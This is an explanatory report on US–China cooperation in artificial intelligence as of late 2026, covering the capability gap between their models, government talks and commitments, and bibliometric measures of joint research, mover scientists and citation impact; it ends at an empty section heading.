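# US–China cooperation on artificial intelligence: joint research, rivalry and safety

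## What cooperation on AI means between two rivals

Cooperation on artificial intelligence between the United States and China covers several largely unrelated activities. People in the two countries do research together, each country uses the other's published work and models, experts exchange knowledge about AI's dangers, and the two governments make commitments to each other. The US and China are the leading developers of AI. They compete for the lead, and each sees AI as a source of military and economic strength, so even a university paper with authors from both countries can become a political matter. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time.

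### The two AI sectors at the end of 2026

The strongest general models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their best models are closed, so customers can use them only by sending requests to the company's servers. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model on their own machines and modify it. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

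China's leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that on its release in October the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. American companies kept releasing models, however, and by 4 December Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

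Estimates of that gap range from about four to ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions that are on the internet, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, gave a similar estimate in April, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

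The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how British and American government testers had the same model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never wrote an attack that took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20.

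Both results can be true, because a model can do as well as its rivals on web pages and still be well behind at breaking into networks. But for someone who wants to misuse a model, the practical gap in breaking into networks is smaller than the measured one. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions keep those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The cyber lag of open-weight models is roughly half a year. Before the Kimi K3 tests, UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

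The lag stems from a difference in computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China, however, leads in published research. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025, up from under 5% in 2000. The combined share of the US and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. The 2025 figures are provisional, but only enormous late additions would change the ranking. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* finds a smaller gap, with China contributing to roughly twice as many AI papers as the US.

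Hung and Poleg count joint papers differently, which matters for measuring cooperation. A joint paper here has at least one author at a US institution and one at a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality. If three authors work in California and one in Shanghai, Hung credits three quarters of the paper to the US and one quarter to China. Poleg counts it as one full paper for each country.

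The United States has far fewer AI papers than China but better models. Hung's explanation is that many of the most cited American researchers have left universities for company laboratories, whose work is less likely to reach the databases. Counting papers, including joint ones, therefore leaves out much of what makes the American sector strong.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Joint research is work that people at institutions in both countries plan and do together. An ordinary example is AgentBench, a 2023 test of how well language models carry out tasks with many steps, by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley. Such work also produces trained students, shared code and habits of working together, which are harder to count than joint papers.

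The two countries can use each other's published work and models without any contact. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took open-weight models published by Meta, an American company, trained them on the outputs of its own R1 model and released the improved versions for anyone to download. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and between rivals it is often unwelcome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Whether such use counts as cooperation is partly a matter of taste, but it is relevant because it carries knowledge across the border whatever happens to joint projects.

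Exchange on safety means sharing knowledge about what can go wrong with AI systems and how to prevent it. In March 2024, for instance, scientists including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua met in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Such exchange mostly concerns safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable or harder to misuse, rather than capability research, which aims to make them able to do more. Some research has both aims. A joint paper on safety counts as both joint research and exchange on safety.

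A commitment between governments is a promise that one state makes to another. At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Governments can make a commitment some time before they arrange how to carry it out. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

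Cooperation can grow in one of these activities while shrinking in another. In one week of November 2026, the US made it harder for Chinese developers to work with American technology, and the two governments also agreed a new commitment on military AI. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. On Friday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent saw no contradiction, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese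 models.

The separation is partly deliberate. American officials kept chip controls out of the discussion when they proposed the incident line in September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Some cooperation also grows without an official decision. In July a software executive told Axios that business use of open-weight models had surged over the past quarter because the flagship closed models were too expensive (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so American firms were coming to rely on Chinese work to save money, two months before the Washington summit.

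### Who decides

No single office in either country is in charge of cooperation on AI. In the US, the White House sets the general policy, which under Trump favours deals with Beijing over global rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Treasury has become the main American voice in the talks. Bessent negotiates with Vice Premier He Lifeng and will chair a new Board of Investment that deals with Chinese investment in the US. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this gives the Treasury much more say over which technologies count as "sensitive" in practice. Combs adds that the department is less quick than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese technology.

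The Commerce Department runs the export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of goods or technology abroad. The controls on advanced chips matter most for AI. In November, the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, which required a licence. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had disagreed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down after Shenzhen.

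Research funders such as the National Science Foundation exert influence less visibly, by deciding which university projects get public money and what scientists must disclose about foreign partners. AI companies decide who may use their models and what to publish, and those choices can affect diplomacy. When Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, officials in Beijing first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, says they then began to worry that Chinese networks would be exposed to a tool China could not have.

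On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy, including the first talks between the two governments on AI, in Geneva in 2024. By 2026, much of the work had moved to economic officials. The commerce ministry announced in September that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, though it was the first only under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The science ministry shapes national research programmes, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides which AI services companies may offer to the Chinese public. State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build models and do safety research. The Chinese side also includes companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

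Beijing, like Washington, is divided. Lee describes a contest between "security hawks", who would accept American chips as a short-term stopgap at most, and "development boosters", who want the computing power now. China has also restricted the chip trade itself, holding up purchases of H200s after Washington had approved their sale.

Talks between the two countries can be official or unofficial. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, participants speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. In unofficial talks, called Track 2, scientists, former officials and other experts meet without that authority. The 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing was unofficial. People in unofficial talks can suggest ideas that an official could not, but nobody has to act on them.

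### Two claims about the effects

Most arguments about cooperation come down to two claims. One is that it strengthens a military rival. Much AI work is dual-use research, with both civilian and military or police applications: a method that lets a delivery drone recognise a doorway can help a weapon find a target. For the claim to hold, it isn't enough that a joint project produced something useful. The project must have given the Chinese military knowledge that it would not have had otherwise, or would have had much later. Where the researchers would have published everything anyway, the joint project may have changed very little. (Chinese critics can make the same argument about help to the Pentagon, and given who now publishes more, it is not a silly one.)

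The other claim is that cooperation makes agreement on AI safety more likely. Researchers who have worked together know whom to call, use the same terms and may have built the tests that an agreement would need. Here too, it is hard to show that the ties made the difference. Lee attributes at least part of the momentum for safety talks before the May summit to the release of Mythos. On that account, Beijing joined the talks because an American model alarmed it, and years of joint papers may have played no part.

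Both claims can be true, because a single piece of work can have both effects. ExploitBench, the public test from Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the 41 software flaws in the Kimi K3 assessment. If American and Chinese scientists developed a test like that together, their governments would have a common measure of when a model has become dangerous, and could base an agreement on it. Developers in both countries would also have a precise list of the skills their models lacked and a way to train for them. The size of each effect would depend on what the scientists shared and what the other side already knew.

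## How much AI research the two countries do together

Studies published in 2026 variously describe US–China AI research as steady, growing or splitting in two. They mostly agree on the raw numbers but use different baselines. Some compare joint papers with the size of the field, some with the papers each country writes with other partners, and some with the number expected by chance.

### What counts as a joint paper

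As before, a joint paper is one with at least one author at an institution in each country. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) uses the same counting method as Poleg, counting each joint paper once for each country, however many of its authors work there. This method gives some odd results.

Under this rule, a Microsoft employee in Beijing is an author in China. This affects the totals because the company's Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, publishes a great deal. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Microsoft Research Asia had written over 600 papers with universities, more than any other company laboratory. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat it as a Chinese institution, separate from Microsoft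 Research in the US. A paper by the Beijing employee and a professor at Tsinghua therefore does not count as a joint paper, although an American company paid for part of the work. A paper by the same employee and a colleague at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle does count, although both authors work for the same company. A database that lists every Microsoft author under the United States would wrongly include the first paper and leave out the second.

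Papers that a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford writes with a Stanford adviser count as purely American. If the student graduates, takes a job at Tsinghua and keeps writing with the adviser, their new papers count as joint. A spokesperson for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told WIRED for *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (2026) that such partnerships often last long after the student has left. The number of joint papers can therefore rise because people have left the United States, which few would consider closer cooperation.

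Professors with posts in both countries are the most awkward case. Read literally, the rule counts everything they write as a joint paper, even a paper with no other author, because they list a university in each country. A paper by one of these professors and four colleagues in Beijing also counts, even if nobody in the US worked on it. The number of researchers listing both American and Chinese affiliations, in all the sciences, fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for the journal Nature described by Scientific American. Some of the decline in joint papers in those years may come from scientists who gave up a second post, or stopped mentioning it, but kept working with the same people.

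A paper with 49 authors in the US and one in Shanghai counts as one joint paper, the same as a paper with one author in each country. Such long author lists are unusual, but Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, point to a multilingual collection of text with 54 authors and a summary of research competitions with 100. They also calculate a stricter figure, the share of all pairs of authors who work in different countries. A paper by one scientist in California and one in Shanghai scores 100%. The fifty-author paper scores 4%, because only 49 of its 1,225 pairs include the Shanghai author.

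The trend depends on which of the two figures is used, because author lists are getting longer. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, and a longer list is more likely to include somebody abroad. In Li and colleagues' data, which cover 13 leading conferences up to 2024, the share of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields. But the share of cross-border author pairs peaked in most subfields between 2010 and 2014 and then fell. Those figures are for all countries together, but if US–China papers follow the same pattern, a rising count of joint papers partly reflects bigger teams.

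Li and colleagues list Hong Kong separately from China, so they do not count a paper by scientists at MIT and the University of Hong Kong as a US–China paper.

### The count, and the size of the field

The United States and China write more AI papers together than any other two countries, by total number. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) used data from Georgetown University and reported more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade, far more than China wrote with Britain or Australia. Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) used another database, Dimensions, with data up to 2024, and reported that China was the strongest research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union.

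The number of joint papers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that Li and colleagues cite. Growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021.

Stanford first reported the 2021 figure as a fall. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, cited Stanford's count at the time of about 9,660 joint papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 the year before. Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the index, said it was unclear whether the recent dip was real or a lag in the data. The next edition reported the 2.1% rise instead. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found a rise of about 3% for the same year, while joint research across all fields fell by 5%. Databases go on adding papers long after publication, so a fall in the newest year is weak evidence of a real decline until the data are more complete.

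The totals from different sources are also hard to reconcile. One source's figure of nearly 10,000 joint papers in a single year seems too high if another's figure of 46,000 in ten years is right. The most likely reason is that the two sources define AI differently. Such differences are common and can have a large effect. Zhou and colleagues collected 496,577 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from 41 conferences and 139 journals. For the same years, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, counted 1,992,760 papers that the open database OpenAlex classifies as artificial intelligence. It is therefore rarely safe to compare totals across sources, though comparing years within a single source is safe.

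A raw count also leaves out how fast the field is growing. WIRED reporter Will Knight had Codex, OpenAI's coding model, write scripts that searched the author lines of every paper at the NeurIPS conference for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many of the results as possible by hand. Of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 conference, 141 were joint papers, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the total number of papers rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

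WIRED called the level "fairly constant", which is a reasonable reading. With numbers this small, a change of that size would turn up by chance about one time in three even if nothing had really shifted. Two years of one conference can't establish a trend in either direction. On the other hand, the list of papers at a conference is final, so WIRED's figures don't have the delay that misled readers of Stanford's first numbers. (The analysis also covered each country's use of the other's models, which involves no joint work.)

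A share of 3% is also small enough for researchers to overlook. Mengye Ren of New York University was communications chair of the conference where WIRED found 141 joint papers, but told The Wire China for *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that, from personal observation, there had been "very few, if any, collaborations across China and the U.S."

WIRED calculated joint papers as a share of all papers at the conference. Calculating them as a share of one country's papers can give a different result, depending on the country. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of joint papers rose steadily up to 2021. American researchers became more likely to write with colleagues in China, while Chinese researchers became slightly less likely, from 2017 on, to write with colleagues in the US. The two rates diverged, despite counting the same joint papers, because China's total output grew much faster.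 By Zhou and colleagues' figures, China's share of AI papers passed that of the US in 2018, and Hung's estimate of nearly 36% of the world total in 2025 suggests that it has kept growing.

Joint papers made up a larger share of US AI research in 2021 than they had a few years earlier, and a smaller share of China's. By this measure, at least, China was becoming less dependent on joint work and the United States more so, although debates about restricting it often assume that China is the side that depends on it.

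### China's other partners

Another measure is the share of China's internationally co-authored papers that have an American author. It leaves out papers with no foreign author, which make up most of China's output, so China's enormous domestic growth doesn't affect it.

The best-known figures of this kind come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that the American share of China's international collaborations fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter in its latest data, which run to 2024. The data cover more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies, including nanomaterials, so they describe advanced technology in general. The trend in AI may have been different, as it was in 2021, when joint AI papers rose slightly while joint research as a whole declined.

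A share of this type can fall even if American and Chinese researchers work together as much as before. Suppose China writes 2,000 international papers, 1,000 of them with the US. If it adds 2,000 papers with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others, and still writes 1,000 with the US, the American share falls from a half to a quarter. ASPI found that China built up ties with those countries, but also that its weighted volume of joint work with the US declined after peaking in 2019. The weighting counts a paper by one American and one Chinese scientist for more than a paper that also has three German authors. Even after the decline, the US was China's largest partner.

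ASPI also corrects for growth with a ratio it calls collaboration intensity, which is two countries' weighted joint output divided by the geometric average of their total outputs (the square root of their product). If one country publishes 10,000 papers and the other 40,000, the geometric average is 20,000, so joint output of 1,000 gives an intensity of 5%. The ordinary average would be 25,000, because it is more influenced by the larger country's output. By this ratio, US–China collaboration is gradually returning towards its 2005 level.

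The timing of the peak fits a political explanation, since the US Justice Department had launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in November 2018. But the peak also nearly coincides with the start of the pandemic. The best evidence for separating the two explanations comes from Kitajima and Okamura, who measured joint papers across all the sciences as a fraction of all papers with an author in either country. This fraction rose quickly from the start of the century, but in 2019 the trend reversed or stalled. They saw no such reversal between any other pair among the US, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan. The pandemic also disrupted travel between China and Japan or Europe, so it probably doesn't explain the US–China change by itself.

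Li and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2024 the US–China pair was the largest at the 13 AI conferences, with about 12.4% of all international collaboration. Its share ranged from about 15% in research on the web and information retrieval to about 8% in machine learning, the subfield closest to the general methods behind today's models. Li and colleagues suspect that political tension hit machine learning hardest. They may be right, but they have no direct evidence for this, and missing data could also explain the low share. Their list of the most cited papers includes BERT and PyTorch, two of the most famous in AI, but gives no institution for the first author of either. The database probably lacks affiliations for many less prominent papers too, and an author with no known institution can't be counted in an international pair. Yamauchi and Katsurai had the same problem with other leading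 conferences, so they took the affiliations from the papers' PDF files instead.

### The count against chance

Two countries that publish a lot of research will write many papers together even if their scientists have no particular preference for each other. To judge whether a tie is strong given how much the two countries publish, researchers compare it with a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows how many links they would have by chance.

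Gallo and colleagues use France to illustrate the problem. In 2021 French scientists wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Relative to its size, Tunisia collaborates with France much more than Italy does.

A simplified null model needs only one formula. Call each paper that connects two countries a link between them. Then the number of links that chance would produce between country A and country B is:

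expected links = (links of A × links of B) / (2 × all links)

In a hypothetical world with 100,000 international research links, countries A and B have 30,000 each. Every link has two ends, so B has 30,000 of the 200,000 ends, or 15%. If A's links attached to ends at random, 15% of them, or 4,500, would reach B. If the two countries actually share 3,000 links, that is a large tie, a tenth of each country's international links, but still a third weaker than chance would predict.

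The simple formula allows some of A's links to attach to A itself, but a country cannot have an international paper with itself. Assigning those links to other countries instead raises the expected number for this pair above 5,000 when there are many other countries, so the simple formula understates the shortfall.

Gallo and colleagues use a fuller method. Their model keeps two facts about each country the same on average, the number of countries it works with and the total number of papers it writes with them, and makes everything else as random as possible. They generated 500 random networks for every year and took the average as the expected number of joint papers. They then measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit for how much the random networks typically vary among themselves:

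z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

A tie with a z above 2 counts as significantly strong. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. They had no such tie with each other. They published fewer joint papers than expected, and the shortfall became increasingly significant between 2000 and 2021. The number of joint papers rose throughout that period and has been the largest of any pair of countries since 2008, but the expected number was higher and rose faster. Two alternative null models gave the same result.

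The finding looks solid, but its meaning is less clear. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are "holding back", which suggests a choice, but several of their results fit a less political explanation. The divergence goes back to the 2000s, when both governments mostly favoured working together, long before the China Initiative. The biggest producers of AI research are also generally diverging from one another. In Europe, for instance, France, Germany and Italy work significantly with smaller neighbours but not with each other. Large countries may need each other less because their scientists can find most kinds of expertise at home.

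Specialisation could add to the gap. Zhou and colleagues found that China's AI research leans towards computer vision and classical statistical methods, while the United States is stronger in language and robotics. Researchers who work on different problems have less reason to write papers together, and the null model does not account for this.

Size and topics can't be the whole explanation, though. Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, moved closer to the US and further from China over the same period. The reason may have been politics, language, old university ties or a mixture. A null model can show that two countries write fewer papers together than their size would suggest, but explaining why takes other evidence.

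### Growing, steady and splitting at once

An invented example shows how the same papers can support all three descriptions. For simplicity, assume that no paper involves more than two countries. The world produces 20,000 international papers in the earlier year and 36,000 in the later one, and the United States takes part in 8,000 of the first group and 12,000 of the second.

| Measure | Earlier year | Later year |
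|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| As a share of US papers | 5% of 20,000 | 5% of 30,000 |
| As a share of Chinese papers | 5% of 20,000 | 2.5% of 60,000 |
| As a share of China's international papers | 20% of 5,000 | 12.5% of 12,000 |
| Against the simple null model | 100% of the 1,000 expected | 75% of the 2,000 expected |

In this example, the first row shows that cooperation grew by half, the second shows no change from an American university's perspective, and the last two suggest that the countries are separating into two blocs. None of these readings is mistaken, and all of them could hold without any American or Chinese scientist having dropped a partner.

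The trend also seems to have changed around 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science database and divided the period into four phases. The West dominated the collaboration network at first, and China grew into a second centre from 2010 to 2016. They describe 2017 to 2021 as "peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain" and the period since 2022 as strategic bifurcation. Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and that one cluster of countries is now forming around China and another around the US.

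The third phase overlaps with the last years in Gallo and colleagues' data, so the same period appears as a high point in one study and as part of a widening gap in the other, as in the invented table. But if collaboration peaked in 2019 and the network has been splitting since 2022, as the fourth phase suggests, the steady growth that Zhou and colleagues found up to 2021 may have ended. Their data and Gallo's stop too early to show this.

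The share of joint papers has probably declined since about 2019, for AI as for other technologies, but a large fall in the number of joint AI papers is much less certain. The fourth phase is consistent with ASPI's data, which also peak in 2019, but the two are not fully independent because both use the Web of Science. Yamauchi and Katsurai point out that such databases contain mainly journal articles and have patchy coverage of conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. WIRED looked at one such conference and found no clear drop in joint work between 2024 and 2025. Joint work may have declined in journals but held up at the top conferences, where co-authors are more likely to have trained together. Zhang and colleagues' figures for 2025 may also rise as more papers are added to the database.

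The best measure depends on the question. The raw count, preferably by subfield, shows how many projects a ban would disrupt. Dividing that count by each country's own output shows which country would lose more, and the two results may point in opposite directions. The share of international papers is the right figure for checking whether China is replacing American partners with others, and the null model for checking whether two countries collaborate less than their size would suggest. None of the four measures accounts for quality, though AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) find in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more influence.

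The 2026 NeurIPS figures will be hard to interpret on any of these measures. In March 2026 the organisers published rules that appeared to bar Chinese companies and institutions under US sanctions. They withdrew the rules four days later and apologised. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and cancelled travel funding, The Wire China reported, and the China Association for Science and Technology kept to its decision not to recognise papers from the conference when it assesses scientists. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said that many colleagues had decided not to submit. If the number of joint papers falls at the conference in Sydney this December, part of the drop may come from US–Chinese teams that still work together but submitted their papers elsewhere.

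## The researchers who connect the two countries

Much of the joint research between the United States and China depends on a small group of people who have worked in both. Kaiming He, a well-known example, studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he and his co-authors developed ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. By the journal Nature's count, their paper is the most cited of this century. He now has a tenured post at MIT and works for Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

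### How often movers write with their former colleagues

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues traced careers like this through 5,399,828 AI papers published between 2000 and 2021. They defined an AI scientist as anyone with at least three papers, most of them on AI, and identified 362,929.

AlShebli and colleagues counted a scientist as a mover if they published AI papers from an institution in one country and later from an institution in the other. They left out anyone who listed several countries at once, so professors with posts in both countries, who complicate the count of joint papers, don't affect the result. They also ignored moves made before a scientist's first publication, so they missed the most familiar kind of move, that of a student who leaves China after a first degree and starts publishing during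 an American doctorate. That student counts as an American scientist who never moved if they stay in the US, and as a mover from the US to China if they become a professor in Beijing.

China and the US were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. Software that guesses ancestry from names classified 98.8% of those who moved from China to the US as Asian, and 96.0% of those who moved from the US to China. Most of the scientists who moved to China were therefore probably returning home.

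Movers might write more joint papers simply because they are older or better known. To allow for this, AlShebli and colleagues used coarsened exact matching. They sorted scientists into groups by career length, the number of papers they published in the year of the move and the citations they had collected by then, and compared movers only with non-movers in the same group. The table shows the share of movers' and non-movers' papers, in the years after the move, that had a co-author in the other country.

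| Where the scientists work | Moved from the other country | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| China | 54.45% | 2.78% |
| United States | 42.21% | 1.46% |

AlShebli and colleagues describe movers as nearly 20 and nearly 30 times "more likely to collaborate", but the percentages are shares of papers, not of researchers. The share of movers who have written at least one joint paper is probably higher.

Movers' share of all joint research depends on how many movers there are. If movers and non-movers published equally often, and no paper had both as authors, movers would account for half of China's joint papers if they made up about one in 20 of its scientists. In the US, the figure would be one in 30. This understates their role, because some of the non-movers' joint papers have a mover as the co-author in the other country. When a Beijing professor who has never lived abroad writes with a former classmate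 at Stanford, the paper counts toward the 2.78%.

After scientists moved to China, the share of their papers with a co-author in the US gradually fell, from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. Among scientists who moved to the US, the share with a co-author in China rose from 45% to 51% over the same period. The data end in 2021, so the ten-year figures cover only people who moved by 2011, well before the China Initiative.

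The table doesn't show that moving caused all the extra joint papers. Someone who already had an American co-author may have found it easier to get a job in the US, and the matching doesn't account for earlier co-authors or shared language. Part of the gap also exists by definition, since a mover has former colleagues in the other country and most non-movers have none. These limits matter less for identifying who sustains joint research, because a small number of people write a large share of the joint papers, whatever the cause.

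*The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2012), an older study of nanotechnology, covers the migrants whom AlShebli and colleagues leave out. It found 83 US-based authors with ten or more joint papers from 2007 to 2010. Of these, 69 had grown up and earned a first degree in mainland China, then moved to the US for a doctorate or a postdoctoral job. Thirty of the 69 also held a guest or part-time professorship in China.

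Wang and colleagues also calculated each author's betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. The US-based authors scored higher on average than those in China, and 20 of the 22 highest-scoring US-based authors had first degrees from mainland China. Such a network can weaken when one person changes jobs. Zhang Zhenyu of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the two most central US-based authors, accepted a full-time post at a Chinese university in January 2011.

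### Whether joint papers are better

AlShebli and colleagues ran a second matching experiment, this time on papers. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. They then compared American-led papers with and without a co-author in China, matching them by year, team size and the last author's institution. They did the same for Chinese-led papers with and without a co-author in the US, and counted the citations each paper received in its first two years.

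Chinese-led papers with an American co-author were cited more than the matched papers throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade, but in the last five years the joint papers were cited significantly more. AlShebli and colleagues write in their abstract that the two countries have "always" been more impactful together, which is true only of the Chinese-led papers. The citation advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other fields of computer science they checked, including databases and computer security.

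They conclude that science could benefit from more movement and collaboration between the two countries. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Early citations are a fair measure of a paper's quality.
2. Joint papers get their extra citations because the work is better, and not because their authors have colleagues in two countries.
3. The same team would have written a weaker paper without the foreign partner.
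4. What was true up to 2021 is still true.

AlShebli and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.85) between the citations a paper receives in two years and in five. Early citations therefore predict later ones, but both could be poor measures of quality. Better evidence is that a larger share of joint papers than of other papers appeared at five leading AI conferences whose reviewers don't see the authors' names. Since this is a share of all papers and not an acceptance rate, it may partly reflect which teams submit there.

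The conference result also helps answer the worry that joint papers do well because they have two national audiences, since anonymous reviewers can't favour a colleague they don't recognise. The worry applies more to the citation counts, because people tend to cite work they have heard about, and a paper by authors in Pittsburgh and Shanghai gets discussed in seminars in both cities. AlShebli and colleagues tested for national favouritism by ignoring American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led papers, and the pattern held. But that test doesn't address this objection. An American-led paper would attract American citations with or without a partner in Shanghai. The partner adds an audience in China, and the test still counts that audience's citations. A better test would count only citations from countries other than the US and China.

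The Chinese audience for research has also grown as China has published more, which could help explain why a Chinese co-author began to bring American-led papers more citations only in the later years.

Selection is a harder problem. Good scientists find foreign partners more easily, and their papers would do well anyway. AlShebli and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the joint papers still did better, especially in recent years. Better laboratory heads having more foreign partners therefore can't fully explain the result. But a professor may save the most promising projects for a colleague at Tsinghua and give the routine ones to local students. The Tsinghua colleague may also be an excellent scientist who would have improved the paper just as much while working in the same department as the professor. This is quite likely, since scientists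 who had moved from the US to China had more experience and more citations than others in China.

The differences between partner countries also suggest a selection effect. American papers had the most impact when the partner was in China, but Chinese papers with American co-authors had less impact than those with co-authors in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada. AlShebli and colleagues raise the possibility that the US has more to lose than China from restrictions, though they call for further research. The ranking seems more likely to reflect differences in topic and team strength than an effect of the partner's country, which would mean that Chinese laboratories could do better work by replacing American partners with Canadian ones.

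Finally, the data stop a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they miss the period when language models took over much of the field and leading companies became more secretive. They also lack papers written in Chinese and the citations in them. This probably makes purely Chinese work look less influential than it is, and joint work look better by comparison.

Joint papers were unusually good, at least up to 2021, and cooperation is probably part of the reason. But most of the likely errors inflate the estimate, so the citation advantage is more likely to overstate the benefit of cooperation than to understate it.

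### Where Chinese researchers work now

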